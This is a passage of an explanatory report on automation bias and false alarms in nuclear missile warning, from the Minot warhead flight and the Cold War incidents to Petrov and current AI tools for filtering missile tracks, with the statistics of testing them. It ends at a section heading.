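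The Air Force made the monthly tests pass or fail, so that a perfect score no longer helped an officer's career. It also gave missile officers extra pay, added staff and invited crews to suggest changes through a program of reviews. These reforms addressed blame, status and staffing, but they kept the 24-hour alert, the part of the problem most clearly connected with sleep.

### Six nuclear missiles flown to Louisiana

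In August 2007, Minot was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for disposal. The missiles traveled in groups of six, each group on a pylon that fitted under a B-52 bomber's wing. Crews were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with harmless training payloads first. For one flight, they had done this on only one of the two pylons, and the other still carried six warheads.

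Planners had changed which pylon was to go. The change appeared in the official movement plan but not in the documents that people in the storage area used to coordinate their work, so the crew went to the pylon on the old list. After that, one check after another failed:

1. On the morning of 29 August, the crew in the storage building should have examined every missile, but did not do so properly.
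2. The crew that came to tow the pylons away also failed to verify what was on them.
3. The munitions control center could have looked up the pylon's status in its database and did not.
4. The crew that attached the pylons to the bomber spent much of the day beside the missiles and did not notice the warheads.
5. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require.
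6. The next morning, a member of the flight crew inspected missiles on one side only, and that side carried the training payloads.

The bomber then flew to Barksdale, and the missiles sat there for most of another day until the ground crew unloading them noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody had known that six nuclear weapons were missing. They were not armed, and a nuclear explosion was very unlikely.

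Having several groups check the same missiles gives less protection when their failures have common causes, as they did at Minot. The base stored nuclear and nonnuclear missiles in the same building, staff relied on an informal schedule, and each group could assume that the one before had done its job. If each group had independently missed the warheads one time in ten, five misses in a row would happen once in 100,000 movements, but these failures weren't independent. The member of the flight crew presumably didn't think he was the last person who could keep a storage mistake from leading to an unauthorized flight of nuclear weapons.

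Investigators blamed a gradual decline in following procedures. The Air Force relieved several officers of command and stripped dozens of people of their certification to handle nuclear weapons. The public findings did not emphasize sleep loss, and most of the missed checks took place in the daytime. Nobody consulted the database that held the accurate information, so the failure did not come from trusting a machine too much.

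A simple automated check might have stopped the movement at the storage building door by comparing the pylon's number with the database and blocking its release. But people finally caught the error, at a base that had no part in Minot's informal schedule and where the unloading crew actually looked at the missiles.

### How a better machine can weaken the check

If the Air Force had installed that automated check in 2007 and it had worked for ten years, the staff would have had less reason each year to look at the missiles themselves. When a machine makes fewer errors, people get fewer chances to find one and less practice at finding them, and they have better reason to trust the machine.

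The effect of rarity follows from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. On trust, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users stay alert when an aid is often wrong.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI arrived to 22.4 percent in the months afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill through lack of practice, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the fall.

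A more accurate program can still reduce the errors that get through, even if it makes the human checker much worse at catching them. In a hypothetical case, a program makes 100 errors in 10,000 target records and the checker misses 20 percent of them, so 20 get through. A better program makes 10 errors, and the checker, now bored and trusting, misses 70 percent, so 7 get through.

The trade goes wrong if the machine improves a little and the person gets much worse at catching errors. If the program makes 50 errors and the person misses half of them, 25 get through, which is worse than the original 20. The trade also goes wrong if managers cite the person's presence as a reason to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. They may assume the person catches 80 percent of errors when the real figure has fallen to 30 percent.

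#### Can training and design prevent it?

Some researchers think training can reduce automation bias. In Skitka and colleagues' study of two-person crews, training about the bias reduced commission errors. The West Point results fit this, although they can't prove it. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as well tested rather than still in testing. They sensibly cared much more about this than about whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

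Experiments on clinical software have found more automation bias when people are busy, short of time or facing a complicated task. Such studies also suggest showing information instead of a recommendation, and showing the software's confidence in each answer. BrainFacts reports that people using AI to assess job candidates did better with ratings on several factors than with one overall score. In the knee-scan experiment, the researchers studied the AI's errors and adjusted the model to make it less likely to mislead the clinicians.

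Telling people that they are responsible seems less useful. It didn't help in the hiring research, and when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried it with airline pilots, it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but a commander may not be able to create that feeling with an instruction. Pilots in the study also sometimes remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so an officer's honest account of a check may be wrong.

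The biggest gap in the case for training is that, in Skitka and colleagues' study, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, since people can learn to question a message on the screen but get no such prompt when the screen stays blank. Alberdi (2009) goes further and argues that calling these errors "over-reliance" can lead managers to choose the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures don't address all the causes of these failures.

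The absence of an alert is evidence that nothing is wrong. If a program finds 95 percent of bad target records, a record it hasn't flagged is much less likely to be bad, so an analyst with a thousand records to review can reasonably spend less time on it. Better training might help the analyst use that time well, but it won't provide enough time to check every record as thoroughly as they would without the program.

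## Confirming an attack from launch data

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine off the coast takes much less. A warning crew has to confirm an attack within that time.

The best public account of how American crews use those minutes is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), in which two senators investigated a run of false alarms and described the system stage by stage. The United States has since replaced the satellites and modernized the radars, but the sequence in the Defense Department's handbook is broadly the same.

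### From a hot spot to a predicted impact

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and software compares the signal with signals from earlier missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so engineers have to choose how sensitive to make the system. Higher sensitivity means fewer missed missiles but more false alarms. Machine learning might separate missiles from lookalikes better, but someone would still have to choose the sensitivity.

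The satellites can follow the missile only during the few minutes that its motor burns. Software uses these observations to estimate the missile's path and predict where it will land. Early predictions are rough because the missile is still accelerating and a small error in its estimated speed becomes a larger error in the predicted impact point. The software therefore gives a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan.

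In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo from a White House military assistant, reported that the fan for one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes after senior officers began conferring, they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The sensors had worked correctly in detecting a launch, but the officers needed a longer track to see where the missile was going.

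Radar can keep tracking a missile after its motor burns out because it detects radio pulses reflected off the missile. But the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. In the 1980 system, coastal radars called PAVE PAWS would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch. The northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would pick up land-based missiles several minutes later, and another radar would track them near the end of their flight.

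| Stage, for a land-based missile | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat | Within 5 minutes of launch |
| Software forms a track and predicts the impact | From the same few minutes, improving with more data |
| Northern radars detect the missile | 15 minutes after launch |
| Crews check the sensors and officers confer | 1 to 6 minutes after an alarm |
| The president decides | 3 to 7 minutes |
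| Impact | 30 minutes after launch |

These are Cold War figures. The detection times follow from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which gives the warning time as 25 to 30 minutes from satellites and about 15 from the northern radars. The time for conferring comes from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The president's three to seven minutes comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, who reports it as the understanding of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

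A president who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning has used about half the missile's flight time. A submarine-launched missile may leave hardly any time to wait. One early coastal radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning in total. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the United States might have full use of its warning system only briefly.

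### Where software acts first

Software classifies the heat signal, forms the track and predicts the impact without human input before an officer sees an alarm. In 1979, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's system also automatically transmitted attack warnings to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. He described this as proper in a report that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

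The satellites and PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate post in Maryland. The other three posts could therefore compare these data with NORAD's analysis. The northern radars reported only to NORAD, so in an attack by land-based missiles, the radar evidence reached the other posts through NORAD's computers, and a fault there could corrupt it.

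Until June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. The officer gave the order, but had so little discretion that a computer would have done almost the same.

After the June 1980 false alarms, the Air Force removed some of the automation. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the commander of NORAD also began to release all outgoing warning messages. This required a person to act at a step that had been automatic, which presumably added some delay.

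### Conferring before the president hears

The crews first establish whether the sensors are working. When they report "high confidence", they may mean only that the equipment is behaving normally. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) mentioned a radar track reported with high confidence a few weeks earlier. The report was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

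At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Odom about a more frightening case. One of three radars on the West Coast indicated, again with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would come down about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote that it was "very chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Under the rules, the duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body close to falling out of orbit.

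The duty officer was right, though partly by breaking a rule. Odom pointed out that the system could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts evaluate an ambiguous signal.
- In a threat assessment conference, more senior officers join them and can take early steps to protect the forces, such as moving aircraft.
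- In a missile attack conference, the participants include all the senior officials and the president.

Display conferences, the lowest level, were routine. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 of them, about four a day, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 for possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats. Most of the routine conferences were about real physical signals or changes to the sensors, so crews spent much of their time sorting real but harmless events.

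Very few of these reached the second level. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and GAO counted five. GAO's extra one, on 6 June 1980, is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), placed the incident below that level. As of October 1980, no one had convened a missile attack conference.

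### What a second kind of sensor adds

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two different kinds of sensor. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects an object, so whatever causes a false reading in one is less likely to cause a false reading in the other.

Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 100,000. Each of two sensors always detects a real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, one sensor will raise about 101 alarms, 100 of them false. Someone who knows only that this sensor has raised an alarm should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

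If the sensors' false alarms are independent, both will raise one on the same day once in a million days. That amounts to 0.1 false double alarms in 100,000 days, compared with one real attack. The chance that a double alarm is real is therefore 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 percent.

Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors. Ten of the 100 false alarms will then be double alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to 1 in 11, about 9 percent.

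| Evidence | Real attacks in 100,000 days | False alarms in 100,000 days | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's alarm | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| Both sensors, independent | 1 | 0.1 | About 91% |
| Both sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1 | About 10 | About 9% |

As with two checkers of target data, a common-cause failure has removed most of the benefit of the second.

Real crews would also require the alarms to match more closely than "on the same day". If both had to come within 15 minutes of each other, chance coincidences would almost disappear, and a double alarm from independent sensors would be real more than 99 percent of the time. With the shared faults, however, a double alarm would still be real only about 9 percent of the time, because a fault that affects both sensors is likely to set them off at about the same time.

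The second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. If the radar detected every attack, the lack of a detection when a missile should be visible would rule out an attack. If the radar misses one attack in ten, the lack of a detection after a satellite alarm lowers the chance of attack from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. This holds only if the missile has had time to rise above the horizon and the radar is working. A radar destroyed by an earlier missile also detects nothing, so crews need to be able to tell a
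 working radar from a disabled one.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose the risk in a severe crisis is one attack per 1,000 days instead of one per 100,000. A single alarm from the same sensor then means about a 50 percent chance of attack. Leaders can reasonably take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But if they overestimate the other side's hostility, they will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real, and better sensors will not correct that error.

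### Five false alarms

The best-known false alarms had different faults, and the second sensor did not always correct them.

| Date and country | Fault | What exposed it | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, United States | Radar picked up echoes from the rising moon | The report made no sense as an attack | Mainly people using context |
| November 1979, United States | Simulated attack data entered the live system | Satellites and radars detected nothing | People comparing separate sensor data |
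| June 1980, United States | A chip put false missile counts into messages | Sensors detected nothing, and the displays disagreed | People comparing sensors and displays |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites took sunlight on clouds for missiles | The attack looked too small, and radar showed nothing | A person, supported by context and a second sensor |
| January 1995, Russia | A research rocket resembled a missile | Its path did not threaten Russia | More tracking |

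#### The moon, 1960

The moon alarm came from a radar in Greenland. The Archive's account is brief, but the radar's computer probably misjudged the moon's distance. A radar echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile 4,000 kilometers away takes less than 0.03 seconds. If a radar sends more pulses before the moon's echo returns, its computer can match the echo to a later pulse and place the object much too close.

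The United States had no operational warning satellites to compare with the radar. In an often-repeated account, officers reasoned that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was unlikely to attack the United States that day because he was in New York at the United Nations. This was good evidence, but a warning system can't depend on where the enemy's leader happens to be.

#### The simulated attack, 1979

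On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The press reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion, because the data came from software for testing NORAD's computers and had "inexplicably" moved into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

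The operations staff could not immediately recognize the attack as false, since a good test scenario should look like an attack. According to Brown, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute because they received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then the Air Force had begun to react. It sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

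Brown assured Carter that the affair showed people could override the computer's mistakes. Other accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, stated that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown denied that any nuclear forces had raised their alert level. According to a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a finding of "false" in under six minutes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he was also defending his own department.

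GAO reported that the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test center to avoid testing software on the live system again.

#### The faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The officer still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

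The fault was in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A bad chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognized the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Checking the pattern would have helped less in November 1979, when the false data came from a realistic scenario.

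Ending the alert took longer than recognizing the error. The episode lasted about half an hour, according to the timeline in a Pentagon talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the threat assessment conference had already started the procedure. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed the false data.

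Three days later NORAD ran the same computer setup to find the fault and reproduced it. Bomber crews started their engines again.

The June 1980 alarm may also be the origin of a famous story about Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which seems more likely. The hour fits the June alarm, and a chip that replaces zeros with twos could easily produce 2,200.

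GAO attributed the affair to faulty procedures and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. This is a better explanation than the 46-cent chip that officials often blamed, because chips will always fail occasionally. NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages. It also added an error-detecting code, a number calculated from each message that usually won't match if the message is corrupted in transit. Both changes were simple and did not require better sensors or more alert officers.

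The 1979 and 1980 faults occurred in computers that handled data from all the sensors. If officers had seen only NORAD's display, having two kinds of sensor would have given them very little protection, because a single faulty computer could have shown both kinds detecting an attack. They were protected because some of the original sensor data reached them by another route.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to war during these alarms, and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent. GAO officials testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because starting an engine too early is a much smaller step than dropping a bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the Archive summarizes, thought officials were too easily reassured. The same false alarm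 during a crisis, or at the same time as a Soviet missile test, might have led nervous officers to launch bombers or worse.

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the 1985 testimony, found that false events were still occurring despite the fixes.

#### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising from Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. By the usual account, Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on. The crews kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was flying away from Russia.

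A second kind of sensor would not have solved this problem. The rocket was real, so a satellite could have detected the heat of its motor and confirmed the radar's report. Dual phenomenology can confirm that a missile exists but can't show what it carries or why someone launched it. As with the Soviet missiles in March 1980, the crews needed to track the rocket for longer. They could have avoided the alarm if someone had passed on the notice.

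### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite warning center near Moscow when a satellite system called Oko reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, then four more. The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

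Physics Today gives his reasons. He thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

In the popular version, Petrov's decision alone kept a computer error from starting a nuclear war. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, call a retaliatory strike "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983 and credit Petrov's judgment with preventing it. Despite its title, NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that his decision "may have" saved the world.

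Pavel Podvig examines the claim on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He writes that Petrov couldn't have stopped the alarm, because the computer automatically sent it up the chain of command once it classified the signal as a launch. At least three higher command centers would then assess the alarm, including those of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Russia Matters also reports that the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, but it describes Petrov as making the ultimate judgment on whether an attack was under way. His judgment was important advice, but he didn't have the authority to order or forbid a launch.

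Podvig rejects another assumption in the popular version, that the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles on a warning alone. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s they were moving toward launching while an attack was still in progress, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the General Staff and political leaders had believed an alarm, he thinks they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but did not launch any missiles.

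This is a strong argument against the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, but weaker as proof that there was no danger. Podvig says someone higher up would certainly have recognized the false alarm, but he accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the alarm. His case rests on Soviet doctrine, which frightened leaders might not have followed. A preliminary command would also have been dangerous in itself, particularly if American intelligence had detected it.

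Petrov correctly told his superiors that the computer's warning was false, though he probably did not save the world single-handedly and couldn't have known how much depended on his report.

His three reasons were good, but none was conclusive at the time. A real attack could have started with a few missiles. The lack of radar detections meant little, because any missiles would have taken several more minutes to rise above the horizon. His distrust of the new, unfinished satellite system was probably his best reason, but a crew that had worked for years with a more reliable system might not have had that distrust.

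## Testing AI for launch-data analysis

Petrov distrusted the satellite computer partly because it was new and unfinished. An officer given a machine-learning tool today needs better grounds for trusting or doubting it, and test results are the obvious source. Public American projects have produced very few test results.

### Pathfinder and the gyrocopter

NORAD developed Pathfinder with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use. *Statement of General Glen D. VanHerck* (VanHerck, 2021), the NORAD commander's testimony to the Senate, describes it as a prototype for combining data from "air domain sensors". Its early inputs were radar feeds, position broadcasts from aircraft, flight plans and weather data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The developers planned to add space surveillance later. Mishra and Reiner present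 Pathfinder as part of the early-warning system for incoming nuclear weapons, but the published tests concern aircraft and drones, not ballistic missiles.

The best-known test used data from 2015, when a man flew a gyrocopter, a very small rotorcraft, through restricted airspace and landed on the lawn of the US Capitol. (Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) puts the landing at the White House.) No single warning system had recognized the aircraft. NORAD fed the recorded data into Pathfinder, which easily detected the gyrocopter. The prototype also raised alerts in other cases where the older systems had failed.

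These replays show that the sensors had collected useful data that nobody was using. VanHerck later said that about 98 percent of the data from one set of northern radars had gone unanalyzed, according to Defense Daily. But the testers chose cases they already knew the old systems had missed. A fair test would also replay hundreds of ordinary days and count how often Pathfinder raised a false alert.

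VanHerck's accounts of its status are hard to reconcile. In early 2021 he said that "we're using it today" in the regional air defense sectors. That June he told the Senate that its benefits would "someday soon be available in real time" to the people on watch. Perhaps the sectors had a basic version and were waiting for a better one.

The Air Force has since replaced the sectors' older command system with a cloud-based one. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes the new system as a single air picture with "automated decision aids". GAO reported that it would build on Pathfinder, according to The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that every NORAD air defense sector in the United States and Canada had the system by September 2024.

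### Removing false missile tracks

Northrop Grumman's software is much closer to nuclear warning because it works on data from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the American satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors. An official Space Force article by Sodders (2023), *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports a workload of more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures describe the same stream of data, about five of the 6,500 are real.

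The software analyzes dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it could cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real event. The same cut would reduce the monthly total to about 1,300 tracks, so operators on a round-the-clock watch would get a new one roughly every 33 minutes instead of every seven.

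This is probably the most relevant published result on AI in missile warning. It would be more useful if Sodders gave the number of real tracks in the study or said whether the software had been trained on any of them.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that the system would still show the operator a doubtful track, with a warning that it didn't look like a real missile. Hiding the track would in effect make the decision for the operator. If the software only labels doubtful tracks, operators still see 6,500 tracks a month, and the time saved depends on how quickly they dismiss the labeled ones.

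The Space Force planned to accept the software by March 2025. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim also gave 2025 as the year of its first operational use. There seems to be no public notice that this happened. Space Operations Command (2025) announced that in September 2025 a space warning squadron in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for the missile-warning satellites, but it is unclear whether that software includes the false-track tool.

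### The 2026 solicitation

In September 2026, DIU asked companies to propose a broader system, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", which would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes DIU's complaint that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. Bids for the prototype were due on 24 September, so the request is not evidence of a working system.

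DIU wants the tool to produce "confidence-scored alerts" for use with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in an automated workflow. It also wants direct links that let the tool drive other command software. The solicitation, as reported, does not mention nuclear warning. But using the tool without an analyst would require much better evidence than using it with one.

Under the reported requirements, new data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Companies must also show "significant" improvement in accuracy over existing systems, but neither Military Times nor ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports a limit on missed missiles or false alarms. The companies will demonstrate their tools in an unclassified test environment, which makes it easier for new firms to compete. Detailed recordings of foreign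 missiles are presumably classified, so the demonstrations will probably use substitute data.

### What counts as a correct answer

"Analyzing launch data" covers several tasks, and good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the others. Each task needs to be tested on its own set of past cases with known answers.

| Task | What developers can learn from | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
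| Detect a launch | Test launches, space launches, missiles fired in wars, and a great many lookalikes | A rocket did or did not take off |
| Classify the missile | Earlier flights of the same type, if there were any | The type that analysts later agree on |
| Predict the impact | Flights with a known landing point | Distance between the predicted and actual points |
| Spot a faulty sensor | Maintenance records and faults that engineers introduce on purpose | Engineers find the fault |
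| Judge intent | Almost nothing | Often nobody ever knows |

Detection has the best data, because rockets take off often and another sensor or a public announcement usually confirms what happened. Mönch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* describes a laboratory where a contractor could try infrared detection software on real and archived sensor data. But developers don't always begin with real recordings. According to an award summary on Inknowvation, a company working on missile-defense radar first used a "surrogate problem" to show that its software could help the radar cope with harmless objects, and planned to adapt the method afterwards.

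There is much less data for classification. According to the NORAD commander's Senate testimony, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (Guillot, 2026), North Korea conducted more than a dozen flight tests of intercontinental missiles between 2022 and 2024. That gives a program very few examples from which to learn several missile types. The labels may also be wrong. In March 2022 North Korea announced that it had flown its new Hwasong-17, but South Korea's defense ministry concluded that the missile was an older Hwasong-15. If the ministry was right, a developer who believed the announcement would have trained the program on a mislabeled flight.

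Machine learning adds little to predicting where a ballistic missile will land, just as it adds little to calculating a trajectory before launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles are harder to predict because they can turn during flight, so even a perfect track of the flight so far doesn't show where one will land. Russia has fielded such vehicles on intercontinental missiles, and Guillot says China has begun to do so.

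*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could look for sensor faults by finding unusual patterns in the readings. Engineers can test this well, because they can corrupt a copy of the data and check whether the program detects the fault. But they will mostly introduce faults they have thought of. Nobody at NORAD had planned for a chip that turned zeros into twos, although a simple comparison of outgoing messages with the sensor data would have caught that fault without AI.

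Judging intent is a different kind of problem, because sensors can confirm a launch without showing its purpose, as with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Guillot told the Senate that China has begun to field a conventionally armed intercontinental missile that can reach Alaska. Even if software tracked such a missile perfectly, the president might still not know whether a nuclear attack was under way. Agahi is hopeful about AI for detection but doubts that it understands enough of the political and military context to judge intent.

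The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a nuclear launch and prevent it. Such predictions are especially hard to score. If the military disables a launcher after a program predicts a launch, the absence of a launch doesn't show whether the prediction was correct.

### How many tests are enough

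Suppose a program has an unknown chance, p, of failing on any one case, and it gets through n independent cases without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is:

- (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times.

If a system's failure rate were 3/n, it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

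| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

One failure along the way would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 million cases.

The first row applies to the false-track study if its 100,000 tracks had the same mix as the Space Force's monthly data, because about 83 of them would then have been real missile events. Discarding none of 83 shows only that the software probably discards fewer than one real event in 28, or about 3.6 percent. The true rate may be far lower. If half the tracks had been real, the limit would fall to 0.006 percent. But at about five real events a month, recording 50,000 would take more than 700 years, so most would have to be simulated or reused.

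At 6,500 tracks a month, the Space Force collects three million in about 38 years, and it could reach that number sooner by replaying archives. Recordings might therefore be enough to show that a program almost never mistakes a harmless track for a missile. Showing that it almost never misses a real missile is much harder, because collecting three million real missile events would take about 46,000 years. The most important case is a large nuclear attack, and no country has a recording of one to test a program on.

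Those figures are also optimistic because they assume independent cases. If the sun glints off the same bank of clouds all afternoon and produces 400 false tracks, those tracks are closer to one test than to 400. Testers should be wary of combining results from different software versions, because a change can break something that used to work.

#### What simulation can add

Simulating three million attacks takes fairly little computing power. But the 3/n rule would then apply only to attacks like the simulated ones, and a real attack might not resemble them.

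Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers think there is a 2 percent chance their simulator leaves out something important, and that the software would fail half the time if it did. The overall chance of failure in a real attack would then be at least 1 percent, and running the simulator another million times would not reduce it.

Engineers can reduce the doubt by simulating launches that have already happened and comparing the results with the recordings. If a program identifies 99 percent of a missile's simulated launches but only 93 percent of the recorded ones, the simulated launches are too easy. Recent wars provide harder comparisons than single test flights. In October 2024, for example, Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in one evening. Such an attack can show how software handles many tracks at once, but not how it performs when nuclear explosions are disturbing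 the sensors and destroying some of them.

### Missiles that nobody has recorded

Some future launches will differ from everything in the training data even if no one is trying to deceive the software. North Korea paraded a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20, in October 2025, and it had not flown as of Guillot's testimony in March 2026. Russia's president has said the Sarmat missile will be able to approach the United States from the south, where the older radars mostly do not face.

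Stengel acknowledged the problem when he told C4ISRNET that developers must add each new weapon to the training scenarios "so that the system knows about it". Until they do, the software classifies the new missile by its resemblance to old ones. This is dangerous because the software is designed to discard whatever doesn't look like a missile, and it could discard the new one.

Developers could measure the risk now by removing every flight of one missile type from the training data, retraining the program, and counting how many of those flights it rejects. Repeating this for each known type would give a rough idea of how the program would handle the next new one. The test requires no new launches, only computer time and access to the archive. No such results seem to be public.

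Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024) ran the closest published experiment, described in *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*. They built tools for infrared satellite data, including a classifier, a filter for false data and a way to compare a new track with past ones. They trained the tools on synthetic data and tried them with six Space Force satellite operators. The operators and software together characterized the data more accurately than the software alone, and the tools were more usable than current systems.

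This fits Ray and colleagues' view that trained operators are especially good at recognizing unusual situations. But six people is a tiny sample, and the comparison is with software working alone. A commander needs a comparison with operators working as they do today.

### What a score of 0.93 means

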